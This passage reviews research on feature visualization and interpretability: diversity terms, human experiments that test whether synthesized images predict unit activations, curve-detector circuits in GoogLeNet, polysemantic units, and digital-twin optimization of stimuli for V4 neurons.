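To show more than one of a unit's preferred patterns, Olah and colleagues optimized several images together and rewarded them for being different. For each image, they computed a matrix G whose entries record how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

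Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

The sum runs over all positions (x, y), so G describes the textures in an image but not their locations. The diversity term is then

−Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (Gₐ · G_b) / (|Gₐ||G_b|)

where a and b label the images and each matrix is treated as a long list of numbers. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. It equals 1 when two images have the same mixture of textures, so maximizing the term pushes the images apart.

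The diversity term helped Olah and colleagues interpret one unit in a middle layer. The unit's first synthesized image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. They concluded that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

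Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely occur alongside them. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, and either the bird or the branch could be responsible. A synthesized image need not include both. The fur unit only partly supports this argument, because its first optimized image also contained misleading details, and the correction took several more images and a check against real photographs. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity term can itself introduce unrelated features, such as eyes. For another unit, which is an early example of a polysemantic unit, the term produced cats, foxes and cars.

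### Can people predict a unit's activation?

If a synthesized image explains a unit, seeing it should help people predict how the unit responds to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet channels with the 2017 method. In the first experiment, ten participants saw reference images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The references were either synthesized images or ImageNet photographs.

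Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthesized references and 91% for photographs, and experts did no better than lay participants. Photographs helped more even on channels picked because their visualizations looked easy to interpret.

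Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. Their reply is reasonable for that purpose, but it leaves open whether synthesized images would be better for predicting responses to unusual inputs. The test was also deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's response range.

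In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim about causes more directly. They started with photographs that strongly excited a unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, a grey or coloured square covered the part whose loss reduced the activation most, and in the other it covered the part whose loss reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. If synthesized images isolate causes, they should be especially useful for this task.

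Four groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image, and a fifth group of 50 saw none. Accuracy was about 67% with synthesized images and 60% with no references. Natural photographs, a mixture of both kinds, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch all gave 66–67%. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored about 63%. The synthesized images carried some information about causes, but they were no more helpful than photographs in this experiment. It tested only one network and used square patches of one size, so a finer intervention might still reveal a difference.

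Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the original prediction test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than synthesized images did in every network where the researchers compared the two. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its synthesized images more useful, but not as useful as photographs. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand. With photographs, people scored about 80% for all nine networks, but their accuracy fell sharply when the two test images were less extreme.

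### Better images and automated tests

The 2017 method also works poorly on many newer networks, where fine noise returns despite the transformations. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter constraint in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Each Fourier component of an image is a wave with a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. Fel and colleagues fixed every magnitude at its average over natural images and let the search change only the phases, so it cannot add extra energy at high frequencies. They let phase vary because people recognize objects mainly from phase.

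Fel and colleagues tested the result on 174 people with a version of the occlusion task, using output units from three networks. Participants who saw the new images predicted activations better than those who saw images from the 2017 method. The older images did not significantly improve predictions compared with seeing none. No group saw natural photographs, so the study does not settle whether synthesized images can be more helpful than real examples. In one network, removing the random crops and noise that they also used more than doubled the activation but made the images less natural. They caution that the constraint has a drawback, because an image may have to look unnatural to expose a mistaken feature on which a network relies.

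Human experiments are slow, so researchers have since looked for automatic substitutes. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced a score that needs no participants and correlates well with the earlier human results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and compares this measure with people's judgements. For verbal explanations, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which a language model writes a description of what activates a feature, and a prediction task then scores the description.

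The underlying test is still whether an explanation improves prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as

P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

By this measure, the synthesized images in the 2021 occlusion study had a utility of about 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07.

### How reliable are the images?

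Even a helpful synthesized image might reflect processing that natural images rarely trigger. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined this possibility in GoogLeNet's output units, whose preferred classes are known. For a class such as crocodiles, they compared how real photographs and the synthesized image activated earlier layers. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 as similar as two of different classes.

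The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A synthesized crocodile thus excited the crocodile unit, but in most layers the activations it produced were little more like those for real crocodiles than those for flowers or pizzas. Activations with a score of 0 can still have something in common, since unrelated photographs also share edges and colours. The comparison covered only output units, while researchers often visualize channels in the middle of a network.

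Geirhos and colleagues also found channels that never became active for any image in the ImageNet training set. ResNet-50, another image classifier, had 156 of them, or 0.69% of its channels, and GoogLeNet had none. Visualizations of these inactive channels looked as ordinary as those of active ones. A channel's visualization therefore does not prove that the network uses the channel on natural images. Someone who controls a network can also deliberately alter it so that its visualizations are misleading while its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes.

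Geirhos and colleagues borrow the idea of a projective field from neuroscience to explain why a preferred stimulus may not reveal a unit's function. A neuron's projective field consists of the cells it influences, while its receptive field depends on the inputs that influence it. They cite a 1988 network model by Lehky and Sejnowski in which some units appeared from their receptive fields to detect edges, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

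In the theoretical part of the study, Geirhos and colleagues examine what an observer can conclude from a perfect visualization. Suppose the observer knows which inputs produce a function's highest and lowest values, and knows both values. Guessing the midpoint for every other input limits the error to half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting this information can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, or even a correct judgment of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

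The difficulty appears with only two pixels, each between 0 and 1. Consider the units

f(x) = (2x₁ + x₂)/3 and g(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂)/3

The functions f and g both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualizations are identical. But for the input (1, 0), f gives 2/3 and g gives 1/3. Erhan's limit on the input's length would distinguish them, because the best inputs of length 1 are (0.89, 0.45) for f and (0.45, 0.89) for g. Even then, an observer would have to know that each function was linear to infer the rest of it.

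These worst-case results do not contradict the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. Trained units may be much easier to predict than the functions in the proofs. Geirhos and colleagues found some preliminary support for this. People predicted a unit's activation better when the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of the search (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of change and people's accuracy). They do not consider feature visualization a dead end, and they suggest designing networks with simpler units.

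In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization would never provide a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and described it as one building block to combine with other tools. They also saw an advantage in dataset examples, because optimization usually produces one extreme image, whereas a dataset contains images that activate a unit weakly, moderately and strongly.

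## Measuring the full range of a unit's responses, 2020–2026

In 2020 Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues set out to describe everything that a family of ten GoogLeNet units responded to, strongly or weakly. Each unit seemed to detect curves at one orientation. The work was part of the Circuits project, a series of articles on the inner workings of neural networks. Researchers disagreed about whether units correspond to recognizable properties of images, and the group hoped that one thoroughly documented case would persuade sceptics or show exactly where they disagreed. Curves suited this purpose because they are easy to draw and the units are only a few layers from the image.

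The group wanted to show that curves themselves excite the units, not something that usually accompanies curves. They also wanted to show that the units still respond when a curve's size, colour or texture changes, that they have no second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

### Natural images at every level of activation

Synthesized images for these units always contained curves, even with the diversity term. This suggests that no other kind of stimulus excites the units as strongly, but another kind could still produce weaker responses. The group therefore turned to photographs from ImageNet and focused on unit 379 in layer 3b (3b:379).

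This unit replaces negative weighted sums with zero. Its sum averaged about −200 before that step, and it fired in only 11% of cases. Among those cases, larger activations were rarer, with frequency falling roughly exponentially with size. The group sampled image patches from the whole range of sums, including those below zero.

| Weighted sum | Typical image patches |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the synthesized image |
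| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly off in orientation or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines or patches without arcs, and some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation |

Many of the patches that activated unit 379 most came from pictures of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find out which part of a picture mattered, the group multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to unit 379. These products plus a constant add up to unit 379's weighted sum, so each product is one unit's exact contribution. The group then synthesized an image from the contributions that showed the curves in the photograph.

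Cammarata also labelled more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images or curves of the wrong orientation. The sample contained the same number of patches from each 100-unit band of activation. The labels matched the activations well, and strong responses came almost entirely from curves.

Sampling evenly from each band hides how rare strong responses are. When the group weighted the labels by how often each activation occurs in ImageNet, most of the patches labelled as curves evoked little or no response. This is a problem for the claim that the unit detects curves, because a good detector should rarely miss one. The group attributed the result partly to labelling errors, which matter a great deal even at low rates when strong responses are so rare. Suppose that 100 patches in 100,000 excite the unit strongly and all contain curves.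 If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of the other patches as curves, that adds 999 false curves to the 100 real ones. The group did not report how often the unit misses a curve, because such errors would dominate the figure.

They instead asked how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation,

E[a] = Σ a·p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of activation a. Rare but strong responses count for more in this sum. If 890 patches in 1,000 produce 0, 100 produce 50 and ten produce 500, the ten strongest make up 1% of the patches but half of the total activation. For unit 379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%.

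The group attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion. The contribution images showed subtle curves in many patches that had other labels. These images are not fully independent evidence, though, because they are made from the preferred patterns of units that feed unit 379, and many of those units prefer lines and curves.

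### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To compare the ten units, the group rotated natural images and plotted the units' activations on one graph, which they called a joint tuning curve. Each unit's activation formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped firing, another started. A few gaps remained between the bumps, and other units that respond to curves in two orientations help fill them.

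Photographs are not labelled with the radius of the curves in them, and the radius is hard to change while keeping everything else the same. The group therefore drew their own curves. They described artificial stimuli as a common method in visual neuroscience and said that experiments on curve-detecting neurons in the brain had specifically inspired theirs. In *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fu (2023) describes a biological experiment of this kind, in which Pasupathy and Connor used 366 shapes with systematically varied curvature to study V4, a mid-level area of the macaque visual cortex.

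The most effective drawn curves raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. They had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in the synthesized image, and changing their colour made little difference. Tight curves activated the unit over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, since a tight arc contains more orientations. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve averaged over many photographs would hide changes this large.

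The units also responded somewhat to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the group drew angles. A unit responded when either side of an angle ran in the same direction as part of its preferred curve, and it responded most when the whole angle resembled that curve. When the group rounded off the corner in stages, the strongest response grew at every stage. This supports a preference for curves over angles, though the group could not test every possible shape.

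Drawn stimuli were not enough to interpret 4a:406, a unit in the next layer. It looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the group considered it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

### Checking the description against the weights

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used a network's weights to trace how its units detect curves. Early units detect edges, later ones combine these into lines and small curves, and the units in layer 3b combine those into larger curves. At each step, a unit has positive weights from units whose preferred lines or curves follow the shape it detects. All ten curve units use nearly the same arrangement of weights, rotated to different angles, so understanding one explains much about the rest.

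The group then built a curve-detecting network by setting about 50,000 parameters by hand, without copying the trained weights. Its units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations, but were less tolerant of changes in colour and texture. The group's account was therefore enough to reproduce the tuning for curvature and orientation, but it left out part of what makes the original units work on photographs.

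A weight deep inside a network is hard to interpret without knowing what the units at both ends respond to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) usually labels each unit with its synthesized image, much as a programmer names a variable. A misleading image would therefore lead readers to misinterpret the weights. Voss and colleagues compare their position with that of neuroscientists who map the brain's connections, since such a map shows which neurons connect but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

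To relate units several layers apart, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of the layers in between and ignore the nonlinear functions. This can hide a strong influence. Let p and q be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right of an image patch, and let two units compute max(0, p − q) and max(0, q − p). A third unit that adds their activations produces |p − q|, so it detects a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Without the max functions, the sum is (p − q) + (q − p) = 0, and fine detail appears to have no effect on the third unit. Voss and colleagues found a cancellation of this kind in real boundary-detecting units. The spike-triggered average of the invented squaring cell is blank for a similar reason.

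### Polysemantic units and directions

The curve units were a favourable case because each has one main preferred stimulus. A polysemantic unit, like the one whose synthesized images showed cats, foxes and cars, responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input, so no single phrase describes it well. *Feature Visualization* cited such units as a sign that individual units may be the wrong things to interpret.

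The alternative is to study combinations of units. If a layer has n units, its activations for one image are n numbers that define a point in an n-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space assigns a weight to each unit, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how far they extend in that direction. Suppose one unit outputs c + v, where c is the amount of cat in an image and v is the amount of car, and another unit outputs c. The first unit is polysemantic, but the direction (1, −1) gives (c + v) − c = v, which measures only the amount of car.

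By 2017, researchers had conflicting evidence on whether single units are more meaningful than random directions in activation space. Szegedy and colleagues found the two equally meaningful, whereas Bau, Zhou and colleagues found units interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues found that many random directions looked interpretable, but at a lower rate than units. When they added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, the image synthesized for the combined direction was a black-and-white mosaic. They had almost no idea, however, how to choose meaningful directions in general. Researchers who study language models now often use sparse autoencoders for this, which are networks trained to express each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection.

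Observers can misinterpret a direction, just as they can a unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated units and directions in BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple theme, but the top sentences from another could suggest a different theme for the same unit or direction. The researchers attribute this partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset, and recommend testing an interpretation on several.

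Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had a language model describe features found by sparse autoencoders, then tested the descriptions on texts that activated the features to different degrees. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples tended to be too narrow to cover the weaker ones, so a description can fit every top example and still fail for most of the text that activates a feature.

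### Optimized images for biological neurons

Physiologists often locate a neuron's receptive field with bars of light, even in areas where neurons may respond to much more complicated patterns. In an artificial network, a researcher can check this practice by comparing the map made with bars to maps made with natural images, gradients and other methods. Fu did this for three image classifiers and found that bars became unreliable beyond the early-to-middle layers, where bars excited units much less than natural images did.

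Optimization offers better stimuli, but nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron's response. Many researchers therefore train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses, then optimize images for that model, which they call a digital twin. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues developed an early example, DeepTune, in 2018 from recordings of 71 neurons in V4. They built 18 models of each neuron and looked for an image that excited all of them, so that the result would depend less on the quirks of any one model. The resulting images showed a variety of shapes and textures. The team did not show them to the animals, so they were predictions of what would excite the neurons.

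In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and Franke recorded more than 1,200 V4 neurons while monkeys viewed photographs, and built digital twins of the neurons from a middle layer of ResNet-50. For each of 55 neurons in one monkey, they synthesized an optimal image and showed it to the animal on the same day. On average, these images excited the neurons more than the best photographs the model had selected from 5,000, even after the researchers matched size, position and contrast.

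The comparison somewhat favoured the synthesized images, because Willeke and colleagues tested only neurons that the model predicted well, and a larger collection might have contained better photographs. They also noticed that the synthesized images, which included fur, grids, curves and eye-like shapes, resembled feature visualizations of artificial units, and they suggest that brains and artificial networks may share computational principles. The resemblance is weak evidence for this because they made the images with a network trained to classify photographs, which could explain part of the resemblance. The recordings are stronger evidence that the images excite the neurons.

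According to Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026), digital twins also predicted that some neurons in mice have a receptive field with two parts, one that responds to a texture and another that requires an exact arrangement of the pattern. Experiments in mice confirmed the prediction.

### Anti-preferred stimuli

Hubel and Wiesel had shown that light in the wrong part of a receptive field can inhibit a neuron. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, asked which natural images suppress V4 neurons most. They first examined the skewness of each neuron's responses,

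κ = E[(r − μ)³]/σ³

where r is the response to an image, μ is the mean response and σ is the standard deviation. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one, in which most values are low and a few are very high. The median was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons but 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50. Many V4 neurons therefore had a range of unusually weak responses as well as unusually strong ones.

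Gondur and colleagues then used digital twins to pick, from 500,000 photographs, the ten predicted to excite each neuron most and the ten predicted to excite it least. When they showed these to a monkey, the typical response was at the 98.5th percentile of responses to random photographs for the exciting images and at the 5.5th percentile for the suppressing images, which was lower than the response to a blank grey screen. The suppressing images had specific and varied content, so Gondur and colleagues call them anti-preferred stimuli.

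When Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the V4 twins from fewer than about 5,000 images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than random photographs or either kind alone. People asked which of two images would excite a twin more also did best after seeing both kinds. Those who saw only preferred images did little better than those who saw none. For ResNet-50 units, adding anti-preferred images to the preferred ones made no clear difference to people's performance.

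The contrast with artificial units depends partly on whether one measures them before or after the network sets negative sums to zero. Unit 379 also has an anti-preferred stimulus, a curve of the wrong orientation, but its negative response to that curve is lost at this step. A V4 neuron with a high baseline rate can signal the same kind of information by firing less.

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found a similar pattern in V1, the primary visual cortex, as well as in V4 and in mice. Neurons with higher baseline rates tended to have less skewed responses. Their activity rose roughly in proportion to an image's similarity to their exciting feature and fell roughly in proportion to its similarity to their suppressing feature. Other neurons were nearly silent for most images and responded strongly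 to only a few, but there was no sharp division between the two groups. A preferred stimulus alone is therefore a better summary of some neurons than of others.

### Tuning maps and verbal descriptions

Researchers can also optimize an image for a living neuron without building a twin. Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used a neuron's firing rate to score images from a generator network, and an evolution strategy to choose the next batch. For each recording site, which could be one neuron or a small group, they ran two generators in parallel, one producing textures and the other realistic objects.

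In V1 and V4, the texture generator succeeded more often. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area, the two generators succeeded about equally often. The final images from a single site could look quite different overall, like a brown curved surface and a bird on grass, but they often shared a local detail. Wang and Ponce therefore suggest that the neurons respond to local features that occur in many objects, and are not truly polysemantic. The evidence is modest. On their measure of image similarity, pairs from the same site averaged 0.414 and pairs from different sites averaged 0.397.

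Wang and Ponce also measured tuning curves around the final image. If G is the generator, z* is the code for that image and vᵢ is a direction in the space of codes, the curve is

r(α) = f(G(z* + αvᵢ))

where f is the neuron's firing rate and α is the distance moved. When the search had reached a high firing rate, 52% of the curves with significant tuning were bell-shaped and 12% rose or fell steadily. When it had not, the figures were 25% and 36%.

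The measured shape of a tuning curve can therefore depend on where the experimenter starts measuring. The invented neuron with a bell-shaped orientation curve fires at about 37, 26 and 7 spikes per second at 10°, 20° and 40° from its preferred angle. An experimenter who tested only those angles would see a steady decline and might conclude that the neuron has no peak.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to describe V1 and V4 neurons in words. For each neuron, they used a digital twin to find the 15 most exciting images among 1.2 million. A language model captioned these images and summarized what they had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the summary, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. For neurons with enough baseline activity, they did the same with the 15 most suppressing images.

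For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best new picture, after adjustments to its position, size and angle, drew a stronger response than 95% of natural images. Random photographs with the same adjustments did so for only 8.8%. Descriptions of suppressing features worked about as well in V4, where the best picture drew a weaker response than 95% of natural images for 97.6% of the neurons tested. In V1 the figure was only 56.6%, perhaps because words specify fine visual patterns poorly.

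The twins predicted all of these responses, and Lad and colleagues did not test the pictures in monkeys. They counted only the best picture for each neuron, so a description could pass even if most of the pictures made from it failed. The test shows that a short description can lead to an image at one end of a neuron's range, but not how well the description predicts responses to ordinary images between the two ends.
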